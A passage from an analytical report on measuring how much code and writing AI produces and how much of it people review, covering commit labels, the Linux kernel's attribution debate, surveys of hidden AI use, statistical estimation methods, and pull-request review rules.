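In its assessment *Agent Trace* (2026), the software consultancy Thoughtworks reports early interest from teams that want to trace AI's changes, because *git blame* shows that somebody changed a line but not whether it was a person, an AI or both. Some products already combine traces with older methods. Span, for example, uses traces for the people and days they cover and otherwise uses the coding tool's own count, so one chart can mix two ways of measuring.

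### Labels on commits

Developers can also label a commit. When a developer asks Claude Code to commit a change, it adds a line beginning "Co-Authored-By" to the commit's description. Barazany counted those labels in a trial with 30 to 40 engineers and found them on 65% of commits. He estimated that the real share was closer to 80%, because some engineers wrote everything with Claude but committed by hand out of habit, which would leave about a fifth of the AI-written commits unlabeled. The label also covers the whole commit, so it doesn't show whether AI wrote one line or a thousand.

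Counts of labels across products are even harder to interpret. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) found 225.8 million commits and pull requests on public GitHub that it could attribute to agents, 83% of them to Claude Code. Amplifying counts Codex's work in pull requests and Replit's in the commits its agent saves after each prompt. Ten prompts to Replit can therefore count as ten commits, while Codex might deliver the same work as one pull request. Amplifying advises reading the total as a sign of market concentration.

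Version 7.0 of the kernel, the core of Linux, came with a document, *AI Coding Assistants*, that told contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI tool and the model. In July 2026, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* proposed reducing the line to "Assisted-by: LLM", for large language model, arguing that the model's name advertised a company's product and gave reviewers little information. According to Linux Stans, the news site LWN then counted the labels in the next release, Linux 7.3, up to its seventh test version, and found them on 1,884 of 18,533 changes, or about 10%.

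Dave Airlie, who maintains the kernel's graphics code, guessed that about 90% of contributors use language models. That figure counts people, while labels count patches. A contributor who uses AI for one patch in twenty belongs to the 90%, but only one of those twenty patches should have a label. Even so, LWN thought the true share of AI-assisted changes was surely much higher than 10%. The Next Web's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked* had predicted that a count of labels would be too low, in part because the guidelines exempt trivial use and a maintainer who cleans up a generated patch by hand need not mention it. Some contributors also knew the rule but did not disclose their AI use.

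Even an honest label gave little detail. David Hildenbrand, a kernel developer, wrote in a July thread that without the label he could not tell whether somebody had used AI, and that even with it he could not tell how (Hildenbrand (2026), replying to the proposal *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*). One participant suggested adding a comment to the label, for instance that the AI had translated the description, generated some tests, or written everything without the sender understanding it. Brauner's reply (2026), in *Re: [PATCH RFC] coding-assistants*, was that the kernel should drop the general rule and let the teams responsible for each part require whatever they needed.

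### Asking developers

Surveys can cover code that no tool has recorded. DX, which sells software for measuring engineering work, asks developers every quarter how much of their merged code they believe AI wrote, according to *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* (2026). It defines AI-authored code as code that AI generated without major human rewrites. This is a form of the first draft rule with an exception for major rewrites, and each respondent decides what "major" means. If a developer rewrote 10 lines of a 100-line file generated by AI, the rewrite would probably not be major, so the whole file would count as AI-authored. If she rewrote 60 lines and applied the definition strictly, she would count none of the file as AI-authored, although AI wrote the other 40 lines.

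DX's figure for the first quarter of 2026 was 27.4%. For the second quarter, DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) gave a preliminary 51.9% in June, and DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026) gave 52.7% in July across the developers in its study of more than 500 organisations. The July report also gives company averages of 24% for the last quarter of 2025, 34% for the first quarter of 2026 and 52% for the second. Its first-quarter average is higher than 27.4%, perhaps because DX averaged the answers differently. The rise from the first quarter to the second was therefore about 25 percentage points or about 18, depending on the series.

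DX expects that developers may underreport AI's share when agents work entirely on their own, and overreport it when they think their employer treats AI use as a sign of good performance. DX also assumes that people answer by remembering how often they hand work to an AI, so it interprets the result as the share of coding work that developers delegate, not the share of lines. The two shares can differ widely, since DX believes that AI tends to write more lines than people do. If AI wrote 50% more lines for the same work, a delegated share of 52.7% would be about 63% of the lines.

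### How attribution changes review coverage

Suppose a company reports what share of its AI-written files a person has read. Its agents draft ten files of 100 lines each. A reviewer reads five of them in full and changes nothing. She rewrites 10 lines in each of four others and reads nothing else in them. She never opens the tenth.

| What the company counts | Inspected | Total | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
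| Files that AI drafted, if she read all of the file | 5 | 10 | 50% |
| Lines that AI drafted, if she read or rewrote the line | 540 | 1,000 | 54% |
| Files whose last editor was an AI, if she read all of the file | 5 | 6 | 83% |
| Files that AI drafted, if she looked at any part | 9 | 10 | 90% |

The third row applies the last-edit rule to whole files. Her small edits make four files count as human work, which removes them from the denominator and raises coverage from 50% to 83%. Those files contain 360 AI-written lines that no person has read, and the company now records those lines as human code.

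The same rule can also penalise careful review. If she had corrected a spelling mistake in each of the five files she read, those would also have become human work. The only AI file left would be the tenth, which she had not read, so coverage would be zero. Reformatting can also make coverage misleadingly low. If people have read 9,000 of a company's 10,000 AI-written lines, coverage is 90%. If an AI tool then reformats 100,000 old lines that people wrote, they all become AI lines under the line-by-line last edit rule, and coverage drops to about 8%.

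A company must also decide whether to record the woman who edited the four files as their reviewer, their author or both. If it records her as the reviewer, 90 unread lines in each file count as inspected. If it records her as the author, those lines leave the AI total. If it records her as both, each ten-line edit adds a file to both the human-written and reviewed totals, though no second person has looked at the file. She is the author of the lines she rewrote, which nobody has checked, and the reviewer of the other lines only if she read them. Recording the writer and reader of each line separately would avoid this confusion, but most of the methods above store only the writer.

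### Counting all work, whoever wrote it

A company could stop recording whether people or AI wrote each change and count review of everything it merges. The version-control system already supplies that total, and a small edit can't remove a file from it. Torvalds' argument about the kernel's label supports this approach because he expects contributors to understand what they submit, whatever tools they used. The Next Web reports that Debian, which distributes a version of Linux, voted in August 2026 to accept AI-assisted contributions. They must meet quality requirements, but disclosing AI use is optional.

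The kernel's developers have also moved toward dropping the label. Jeff Layton proposed removing it in July 2026, arguing that not everybody used it, that it gave AI companies free advertising, and that nobody had explained what the data were for. At a meeting on 8 October, maintainers agreed to drop it. About a week later, Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* described the change as widely supported but not yet merged. The current Linux kernel documentation on AI assistants has no section on attribution.

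Without a record of who wrote what, nobody can tell whether people review AI work as thoroughly as human work. A company that doesn't know what share of its work AI wrote can't calculate the limits given in the previous section.

It also matters who wrote an unread line. At least one person has thought about a line that a person typed, but perhaps nobody has thought about one that an agent wrote. Two companies could both review 90% of their code, with staff writing the unread tenth at one company and agents writing it at the other. To work out how much of its code no person has ever looked at, a company needs to know who wrote each line as well as who reviewed it.

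Removing the label also deprives reviewers of a cue. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, at first told Layton that the project should get people to follow the rule, because he wanted a signal that somebody had used a language model (quoted in the same thread by Koolstra, 2026). He later supported removal. Pinchart (2026), replying to Layton, asked that the documentation keep the duty to disclose even if the label went. In October he argued that a policy tells people what a project wants even if some of them ignore it. Projects that prohibit AI contributions can't drop attribution, since they need it to enforce the ban. Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) reports that most open source projects have banned or heavily restricted such contributions.

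The kernel's maintainers suggested that contributors use the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of changes, to explain how they made a patch. A reviewer learns more from the letter than from the label, but free text is hard to count. Under the documentation, the person who submits a patch is still responsible for reviewing all the AI-generated code in it, but the project no longer has even a rough count of the patches that contain such code.

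## AI use that workers do not report

The kernel's maintainers could count AI-assisted patches only when contributors labeled them, and many did not. A company that asks its staff to declare AI use has the same problem. Undeclared work is missing from the denominator, so review coverage looks higher than it is.

Suppose a company's staff write 1,000 documents with AI help in a month and declare 600 of them. Reviewers read 540 of the declared documents, so the company reports coverage of 540 ÷ 600, or 90%. If nobody reviewed the 400 undeclared documents, the true figure is 540 ÷ 1,000, or 54%.

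The undeclared documents may still get some review, since in many offices a manager reads important documents no matter who wrote them. If this review reaches half of the 400, people have read 540 + 200 = 740 documents, and coverage is 74%. But the manager doesn't know that AI helped with those 200, so she may not look for faults typical of AI, such as invented references.

In general, let staff declare a share *d* of their AI-assisted work, and let people review a share *c* of the declared work and a share *u* of the rest. Then

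true coverage = d × c + (1 − d) × u

The company reports c, which is correct only if staff declare everything or people review undeclared work as often as declared work. Its records contain c but not d, so it has to estimate d by asking people or examining the work.

### Asking workers what they hide

In a global study with the University of Melbourne, the accounting and consulting firm KPMG (2025) reported that 57% of employees had used AI at work in non-transparent ways. The study surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries from November 2024, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. More than 32,000 of them were workers, according to Melbourne Business School.

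The questions began "At your work, how often have you…", and the items included avoiding revealing AI use and presenting AI-generated content as one's own. Answers ran from "never" to "very often". For similar items, KPMG's percentages include everyone who did not answer "never". For example, 66% had relied on AI output without evaluating it, including 24% who had done so rarely. If KPMG counted the 57% in the same way, it includes workers who hid AI use once and workers who hide it every day. The denominator may also exclude the 27% of employees who never use AI intentionally, because KPMG presents these results as a finding about employees who use AI. If both are true, about 42% of all employees had hidden AI use at least once.

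Surveys by companies that sell workplace services give other figures. Caldwell (2026), in *Nobody at work wants to admit they use AI*, cites an April 2026 ResumeBuilder survey of 1,000 full-time US employees. Of the respondents already anxious about layoffs, 62.8% had never told their manager that AI was doing the work. BetaNews' *Almost half of Gen Z hide their AI use at work* reports that 45% of employees in a survey for the company Slingshot kept their AI use quiet. BriefGlance's *45% of Employees Conceal AI Use at Work, Citing Perception Fears* puts the number of respondents in that survey at 500.

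These surveys can't show whether people answered truthfully. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, compared answers with records of behaviour on Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. In July 2026 they asked 504 workers directly whether they had ever used an AI tool to help complete a Prolific study, and 11.3% said yes. Another 1,996 workers took part in a *list experiment*, which hides each person's answer to a sensitive question. Respondents state how many items on a list are true of them, but not which ones. Only some respondents' lists include the sensitive item, so the difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share of people it applies to. The estimate was 14.2%, which was not significantly different from the result of asking directly.

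The researchers also examined the ChatGPT histories of 408 other workers, all of whom used ChatGPT at least weekly, and matched them to the workers' Prolific records. ChatGPT had helped 68% of these workers with at least one study, but it had helped with only 1% of the group's 712,930 submissions. Of the assisted submissions, 64% came from 5% of the workers. The 68% is a count of people under the any-part rule, since one assisted submission is enough to count a worker. The 1% is a share of submissions, as a review coverage figure would be.

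The gap between 14% and 68% does not measure lying. Only about 63% of the surveyed workers used ChatGPT every week, so the groups differ. The 408 workers also averaged about 1,750 submissions each, which left many chances for them to use AI and for the researchers' classifier to make a mistake. If the classifier wrongly flagged one submission in a thousand, a worker who made 1,750 submissions without AI would have an 83% chance of being counted as an AI user.

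### How the wording changes the answer

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI. Until November 2025 it asked about use "in producing goods or services". According to the Federal Reserve (2026), about 9% of firms were using AI at the end of June 2025. When the bureau began asking about use "in any business function" instead, measured adoption nearly doubled, to 18%, according to Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*. A bakery that used AI only to answer customers' emails could truthfully say no to the old question and yes to the new one.

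Real growth explains only a little of the jump. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, calculates that adoption on the old question grew by 68% in the year to September 2025. At that pace, two more months would have raised adoption from 10% to about 11%. Adoption on the new question stayed between 17% and 20% from December to May, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

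Estimates of AI use also depend on who or what the survey counts. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, reports that 18% of firms use AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees, because large firms use AI more. Allen reports that about 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work. Estimates also depend on how often someone must use AI to be counted. In a February 2026 Gallup survey of 23,717 US employees, which Kemp describes in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, 13% used AI daily, 28% at least a few times a week, and 50% at least a few times a year.

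A company's declaration form can have the same faults. If it asks "Did AI write this document?", someone who had AI translate her own draft may honestly answer no. Other forms don't give some workers an accurate answer to choose. In *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a case study of eleven software teams, the only option for workers who knew the AI policy was "Yes, and follows it", so those who knew the policy but didn't follow it could not say so.

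Headlines can also misreport survey results. An article by Smith (2026) on "shadow AI" ran under a headline about 42% of employees using AI in secret. The Employment Hero survey behind the article found that 42% feel they are cheating when they use AI at work, but workers who feel that way may still tell their managers.

### Estimating AI use from word frequencies

Researchers can also estimate how common AI assistance is across a large collection of texts without deciding which texts had it. Language models use certain words unusually often, such as "delves" and "potential", and these words became more common in scientific papers after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

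Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, start with the share of papers that contain a given word. Let *h* be the share that would contain it if people wrote everything, *m* the share of AI-assisted papers that contain it, and *s* the unknown share of papers that are AI-assisted. The share of all papers that contain the word is then

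q = (1 − s) × h + s × m

Solving for s gives

s = (q − h) ÷ (m − h)

The researchers count q directly and estimate h by extending the word's trend from 2018–2022. They can't observe m, but it can't exceed 1, so

s ≥ (q − h) ÷ (1 − h)

In December 2025, 50% of the abstracts studied contained the word "these", while the earlier trend predicted 33%. At least 0.17 ÷ 0.67, or 25%, were therefore AI-assisted. Counting abstracts that contain any word from a long list gives a closer estimate. Nearly every AI-assisted abstract should contain at least one of these words, which brings the lower limit close to the true share. In simulations with 100,000 documents a year, the method came within two percentage points of the correct share.

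A study of 1.19 million open-access biomedical papers estimates that 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers published in December 2025 had AI assistance. The full-paper figure counts a paper if even one paragraph was edited with AI. For 255-word passages, the estimate was 68% in Discussion sections and 32% in Methods sections.

Earlier estimates were much lower. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) estimated that at least 10% of 2024 abstracts were LLM-assisted. The published version raised this to at least 13.5%, according to *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026). Holzwarth and colleagues estimate 31% for the same year, from a somewhat different set of papers. The older studies presented their results as minimums and used the gap q − h, which for the word "these" would give 17% instead of 25%.

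Another approach is to have a language model produce sample text and use the word frequencies in that text as m. The result depends on the model and the instructions it receives. According to Holzwarth and colleagues, two studies that did this for the same computer science abstracts produced estimates of 18% and 35%. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) notes that the 35% estimate relied on one model's response to one revision prompt.

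Extending the old trend becomes riskier each year. People may pick up the models' vocabulary, which would make the estimate too high, or avoid the well-known words, which would make it too low. A company could apply the method to its own documents if it had enough of them from before 2023. If it produced 2,000 documents in a month and the estimate was 50%, about 1,000 were AI-assisted, and the 600 declarations would cover about 60% of them. The estimate would be less precise than one based on 100,000 papers a year, and it wouldn't show which documents were undeclared, so reviewers couldn't read them.

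### Estimating the total from two incomplete lists

*Capture-recapture* estimates the size of a group from two incomplete lists of its members. Its name comes from counting wild animals, where biologists mark the animals they catch and later see how many of a new catch have marks. Suppose the company runs an AI detector on all its documents. The detector finds 500 AI-assisted documents, and staff had declared 300 of these. If the detector is equally likely to find declared and undeclared documents, its list is a fair sample of all AI-assisted work. Staff declared 60% of the sample, so they probably declared 60% of the whole. The total is then

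600 × 500 ÷ 300 = 1,000

This gives the company the missing denominator, and its coverage falls from 90% to 54%, plus whatever ordinary review adds.

The weak point is the assumption that declaring and detection are independent. People who hide AI use have a reason to remove its traces, for instance by rewording the sentences that sound most like a chatbot. The detector would then find fewer of their documents. When it finds different shares of the two groups,

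estimated total = declared + undeclared × (share of undeclared found ÷ share of declared found)

In the table below, the true total is always 1,000, staff declare 600, and the detector finds half of those. The last column divides the 540 reviewed documents by the estimated total.

| Share of undeclared documents found | Detector's list | Estimated total | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 600 | 1,200 | 45% |
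| 50% | 500 | 1,000 | 54% |
| 25% | 400 | 800 | 68% |
| 10% | 340 | 680 | 79% |
| 0% | 300 | 600 | 90% |

If people who hide AI use remove every trace of it, the method returns the 90% that the company started with. The error can also be in the opposite direction, as in the top row, if people who declare AI use edit the output carefully while those who hide it paste the output in unchanged.

Both lists may also miss the same kinds of work. Sehgal and colleagues found that 53% of assisted submissions included AI help with choices, ratings or exact answers, but Prolific's detector checks only open-ended text. If an office detector can't read spreadsheets, and staff don't think to declare using AI on them, the estimate leaves out most AI-assisted spreadsheets.

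False alarms push the estimate up. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale measured them for the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) by running a detector on abstracts submitted before ChatGPT existed. It flagged 40 of 18,467, or 0.22%. If the company also had 5,000 documents written without AI, that rate would add 11 to the detector's list and raise the estimate from 1,000 to 1,022. A 2% false alarm rate would add 100 and raise the estimate to 1,200. The test does not show how much AI text the detector misses.

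A company can check the independence assumption by drawing a random sample of documents that are on neither list and finding out how people wrote them, either from software logs or by asking the writers without threat of punishment. Auditors do something similar when they test whether a list is complete. If the sample suggests that the detector finds only a quarter of undeclared documents, the 200 it found imply 800 undeclared documents in all, and the total is 1,400 instead of 1,000.

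### Why people conceal AI use

*Underreporting of AI use* (2024), by Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas, describes a survey of 338 university students. About 60% said they used AI themselves, while respondents put the share among their peers at about 90%. According to the University of Chicago, where they work, the researchers then asked other students to explain the difference, and most pointed to shame and the fear of seeming unable to do the work.

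The 30-point gap is weaker evidence of underreporting than it looks. Students may be underreporting their own use, overestimating their peers' use, or both, according to KQED. Imas explained in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* that the question about peers asked students to think of a representative friend. If 60% of students use AI, the typical friend is a user, so almost everyone could truthfully answer yes.

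A list experiment gives stronger evidence. The Cheat Sheet's *Research: AI Cheating is Nearly 3x What Students Admit* covers a May 2023 study of nearly 1,400 undergraduates in Vietnam. The list method found almost three times as much AI cheating as direct questions did. On Prolific, the two methods gave nearly the same result, perhaps because the question there covered all AI help, including help that the studies allowed.

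Some workers who don't report AI use are not hiding it. In the Slingshot survey, the youngest workers mostly feared being judged or appearing to cut corners, while the older groups mostly saw no need to mention it. Fear of losing their jobs may also keep some workers from reporting it. In the ResumeBuilder survey, the share of anxious workers who had not told their manager rose to 74.3% at companies that had already laid people off. In medical publishing, Matsubara argues in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing* (2026) that authors may expect lower marks for a polished manuscript if they disclose AI help, and may be unsure where grammar checking ends and editing begins.

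### What disclosure rules change

Disclosure rules seem to have had little effect on how much people use AI. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) studied 5,114 journals. About 70% had AI policies, and nearly all of those policies required disclosure. AI-written content grew at about the same rate in journals with and without a policy. Of 75,172 papers published since 2023, only 76 disclosed AI help with writing.

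He and Bu conclude that in early 2025 there was one disclosure for every 40 papers with signs of AI use. But they calculated this by dividing the proportion of AI content by the proportion of papers that disclosed AI use. If AI wrote 17% of the text, more than 17% of the papers probably contained some of it, so the gap could be wider. It could also be narrower, because they searched only the methods and acknowledgments sections, and some journals ask for the statement elsewhere, such as in the cover letter.

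Asking every author directly produces more disclosures. BMJ Group, a medical publisher, began requiring authors to disclose AI use in April 2024. *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues) found that authors declared AI use in 5.7% of 25,114 submissions over the following months. The paper contrasts this with surveys in which 50% to 76% of researchers said they used AI, but those are shares of people, not papers. A closer comparison is Holzwarth and colleagues' estimate that 52% of biomedical papers in 2024 had AI assistance. If that rate also held for BMJ Group's submissions, authors declared AI use in about one in nine AI-assisted manuscripts. AACR also required disclosure, and fewer than 25% of authors disclosed their AI use, according to *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price,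 2025).

Bans have not worked much better. AACR prohibited AI in peer review in late 2023, and the number of flagged reviews fell from 46 to 34 in a quarter before rising again. On Prolific, researchers approved payment for all 60 AI-assisted submissions that had a recorded payment decision and instructions visibly prohibiting AI. KPMG found that behaviour such as uploading company data to public AI tools was most common where employers banned generative AI (67%), followed by workplaces with a policy guiding its use (56%) and those with no policy (33%). This may be partly because workers without a policy have fewer rules to break, or because employers impose bans after problems occur.

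A disclosure rule can also distort the coverage figure that depends on it. If declaring AI use brings extra checks and delays, staff have a reason to declare less. Suppose staff use AI on 1,000 documents and declare 600, and reviewers read 540 of those. Reported coverage is 90%, while true coverage, leaving out ordinary review, is 54%. If staff declare only 400 and reviewers still read 90% of them, reported coverage stays at 90% but true coverage falls to 36%. If the company instead persuades staff to declare 900 and reviewers read the same 540 documents, reported coverage falls to 60%, even though true coverage is still 54%.

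## Pull requests: when a code change counts as reviewed by a person

The pull request is the usual unit of review in software. Platforms such as GitHub record who reviewed each one, so teams can count reviews without asking staff to report them. A GitHub reviewer can choose "Comment" to give feedback without a verdict, "Approve" to accept the changes for merging, or "Request changes" to ask for corrections first. Administrators can also require a set number of approvals before anyone merges.

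An approval shows who gave it and when, but not which lines that person read. A reviewer who studied 500 lines for an hour leaves the same record as one who only glanced at the description, which may not match the code.

An approval can also be out of date. Suppose a colleague approves a change of 200 lines, and the author's agent then adds 300 more. Unless the project has turned on the setting that cancels old approvals, the platform still shows the request as approved, although the colleague saw only 200 of the 500 lines.

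### Three written rules

Amplifying tracks how often people review agents' pull requests. According to its *Methodology*, a merged pull request counts as human-reviewed only if it has a reviewer who is neither its author nor a bot. The rule doesn't require approval, so one comment on one line would apparently be enough. Amplifying also publishes a weekly count of merged pull requests with no review record. A bot's review counts as a review in that series, so a pull request that only a bot examined counts as reviewed there but not under the human-review rule.

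The human-review figure covers only public projects that belong to an organisation or have at least ten stars (GitHub's bookmarks). Without this limit, people merging their own work in small personal projects would dominate the result. Amplifying also caps how much any one project can contribute.

Of 268 agent pull requests merged between 30 July and 28 August 2026, 44% had a human reviewer. These were still the latest results in the December edition of Amplifying's market report, but according to its summary, most merged agent work passes a human reviewer. That was true of an earlier sample in Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026), where 55.7% of 230 requests merged in May and early June had a human reviewer. Samples this small have a margin of error of about six percentage points, so chance alone probably does not explain the drop. The mix of agents may explain some of it, since the later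 results include at least one agent that the earlier ones did not.

Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* (2026) gives rates for each agent:

| Agent | Merged requests with a human reviewer | Share of requests merged | Median time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 80.5% | 68.1% | 33 minutes |
| Cursor | 77.8% | 74.2% | 61 minutes |
| Devin | 51.6% | 69.6% | 23 minutes |
| ZCode | 31.6% | 85.1% | 20 minutes |
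| Claude Code | 30.5% | 91.2% | 38 minutes |
| OpenAI Codex | 28.6% | 85.5% | 8 minutes |
| Jules | 12.5% | 62.3% | 57 minutes |

The overall 44% is close to the plain average of these seven review rates, 45%, although some agents open far more pull requests than others. In one week of November 2026, Claude Code opened about 1.7 million public pull requests, Codex 293,000 and Cursor 115,000. Weighting the review rates by weekly counts like these, which exist for every agent in the table except ZCode, gives about 33%. This figure is rough because the counts include small personal projects and requests that nobody merged.

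OpenSSF Scorecard, a tool from the Open Source Security Foundation that rates projects' security practices, uses a different rule. It checks roughly the last 30 commits for either an approval or an "implicit review", meaning that the person who merged the change is not the one who committed it. Reviews by bots, including AI systems, do not count. According to the tool's 2024 documentation, a project starts with ten points and loses three if any change from a bot lacks review, seven if one change from a person does, and all ten if several changes from people do. A project that reviewed 28 of its last 30 changes would therefore score zero if people made the other two, and seven if bots made them. The tool may have changed since then, as a result from April 2026 reads "Found 0/27 approved changesets -- score normalized to 0", which suggests a proportional score.

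SLSA, a standard for protecting software from tampering, has the strictest rule of the three. At the highest level of SLSA's *Source*, which covers how projects manage source code, at least two trusted persons must agree to every change to a protected branch, either the uploader and a reviewer or two reviewers. The standard defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. Approval must cover the final version, so in the example above somebody would also have to review the 300 added lines.

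SLSA lets an organisation exempt a "trusted robot" from review, such as Dependabot, which updates the outside packages a program relies on. A company might want to exempt its coding agent too. But SLSA requires that no one person can influence the robot's identity or codebase, and a single developer can steer an agent with a prompt. The definition doesn't mention the robot's instructions, so a company could argue that prompting an agent doesn't break this rule.

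The two-person rule also assumes that an uploader knows what she is uploading. If she submits an agent's work without reading it and a colleague reviews it, two trusted persons have agreed to the change, but only one has read it.

### Who opened the request

A developer asks an agent for a change, reads every line of the result and merges it. The agent might work in her terminal, with the pull request opened under her own account, or it might open the pull request under a bot account, with her approval before merging. Some rules treat these two cases differently, even though she reads the same lines in both.

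| Rule | Opened under her account | Opened under the agent's bot account |
|---|---|---|
| Amplifying: a reviewer who is neither author nor bot | Not reviewed | Reviewed |
| Scorecard: an approval, or a merger who is not the committer | Not reviewed | Reviewed |
| GitHub: approvals required for Copilot's requests | Does not apply | Her approval does not count |
| SLSA: two trusted persons | Not met | Not met, unless the agent has an exemption |

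Under Scorecard's rule the developer would not even have to read the bot's change, because merging it is already an implicit review.

GitHub is stricter with its own agent. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a project requires approvals, a developer's approval of a Copilot pull request does not count toward the required number, and another reviewer must approve it. An earlier version of GitHub's instructions addressed this rule to the person who had asked Copilot for the change, which treats that person as something like the change's author. A tracker that records only a bot author and a human approval would still count the request as human-reviewed.

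Under Amplifying's rule, coverage can depend heavily on which account the agent uses to open pull requests. Suppose a company merges 100 agent-written requests in a month. The developer who prompted the agent reads each one, and a colleague also reviews 30 of them. The rule gives 30% coverage if the requests open under the developers' accounts, and 100% if they open under a bot account and the developers approve them.

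Account differences probably explain some of the gaps between agents in Amplifying's table. Copilot's coding agent, Devin and Jules open pull requests through their own bots, while agents that run only in a terminal open them under the user's name. But Jules has the lowest review rate, so account type cannot explain all of the gaps.

People also read some changes before the pull request exists. LogicStar, which runs another public tracker of agents' pull requests, notes that Codex creates a pull request only after a person approves, whereas Copilot opens drafts without asking. A Codex user may have read the whole change by then and merge it within minutes. Codex's median of eight minutes is consistent with this, but also with users merging changes they haven't read.

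A company can avoid much of this confusion by reporting both the share of changes that at least one person has read and the share read by someone other than the person who prompted the agent. In the example these are 100% and 30%, whichever account the agent uses. The company can calculate the second figure from the platform's records if it also knows who prompted the agent. For the first, it has to ask developers to confirm that they read what they submitted.

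### What merge rates add

Much of the research on agents' pull requests examines whether projects merge them. Platforms record this more clearly than whether anyone read the requests. Much of this research uses AIDev, a public dataset that held 456,535 agent-written requests from 61,453 projects when it was introduced in 2025. The requests came from five agents: Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code.

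Merge rates depend on which pull requests are in the denominator. LogicStar divides merged requests by closed ones, while other trackers divide by all requests, including those still open. If agents open 100 requests and a project merges 60, rejects 15 and leaves 25 open, the merge rate is 80% by LogicStar's method and 60% by the other.

A merge is weak evidence that anyone reviewed the work. In Amplifying's table, the three agents with the highest merge rates all have review rates below a third, probably because many of their users merge their own requests. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) reports that, in the AIDev data, reviewer engagement had the strongest correlation with whether a project integrated an agent's request. Both findings can be true, because a request that nobody looks at may stall in a project that relies on reviewers but goes straight in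 where the author can merge alone. Reviewers may also spend more time on requests that already look promising.

The number of people involved seems to matter little to whether an AI agent's pull request is merged. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports research by Raida and Hou in which projects merged 81.2% of agents' pull requests with a single reviewer and 80.3% of those with several people involved. The single-reviewer requests were mostly new features and the others mostly fixes, so the similar merge rates do not establish that one reviewer catches as much as several.

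Edits made before merging are better evidence that somebody read the code. Maintainers of 157 open-source projects merged 83.8% of 567 pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code. They merged 54.9% of those without changes and the other 45.1% after changes. Somebody must have looked at most of the changed requests, but the unchanged ones may have needed no edits or may not have been read.

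### Constant coverage, longer requests

Pull requests are getting longer. Across more than 400 companies measured by DX, the median grew from 44 changed lines in July 2025 to 72 in June 2026. DX describes this as "nearly doubled", but the rise is 64%. Greptile, which sells AI code review, reports that its median rose from 57 lines to 76 between March and November 2025. The two companies have different customers, so their medians are hard to compare directly.

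If a team reviews a constant share of its pull requests, the amount of unread code grows as the requests get longer. The table below shows this for an invented company that merges 1,000 requests a month and always reviews 90% of them. It treats DX's medians as averages. The last column also assumes 25% more requests. Half of the engineers in the LeadDev survey had seen an increase at least that large.

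| | July 2025 | June 2026 | June 2026, with 25% more requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests merged | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,250 |
| Lines per request | 44 | 72 | 72 |
| Requests reviewed | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Lines in reviewed requests | 39,600 | 64,800 | 81,000 |
| Lines in unreviewed requests | 4,400 | 7,200 | 9,000 |

The reported figure stays the same while the amount of unread code doubles. To keep unread code at 4,400 lines, the company would have to review 95% of its pull requests.

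The reviewers' work doubles too. With no extra time, they would have to read each line in half the time or approve some requests without reading them fully. If they read at their old pace and stopped at 39,600 lines, they would cover 44% of the code, but the platform would still show 90% if they approved the same share of requests as before.

The average pull request is usually longer than the median one because a few are very long, and agents may add more of these without moving the median much. Counting lines per developer avoids this problem, and Greptile reports that this figure rose from 4,450 to 7,839. If people read 90% of pull requests both before and after the rise, and read and unread requests had the same average length, unread lines per developer would rise from 445 to 784.

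### Whether an AI can be the reviewer

Because of this volume, some companies also have an AI review code. Anthropic uses an automated Claude reviewer, and found in a retrospective test that running it on every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site.

The result is good evidence for adding an AI reviewer but weak evidence for replacing people with one. The test used only bugs that reached the product, so it left out every bug that people had caught. Suppose a change process produces 100 bugs, people catch 90, and the other 10 cause incidents. An AI reviewer that catches a third of those 10 leaves about 7. The test doesn't show how many of the other 90 it would have caught. If it caught a third of those too, a company that replaced its people with the AI would release about 67 bugs instead of 10.

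Anthropic also describes the missed bugs as mistakes by its engineers. The reviewer might do worse on code that Claude wrote, if the same kind of model tends to overlook the errors it makes. Its performance on Claude's code matters more than its record on older code at a company where Claude writes more than 80% of merged lines.

GitHub's Copilot normally leaves a "Comment" review, usually in less than 30 seconds, and this does not count toward required approvals. Since September 2026, administrators can let Copilot approve pull requests, and these approvals do count, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The feature is in public preview and is off by default. New commits cancel Copilot's approval.

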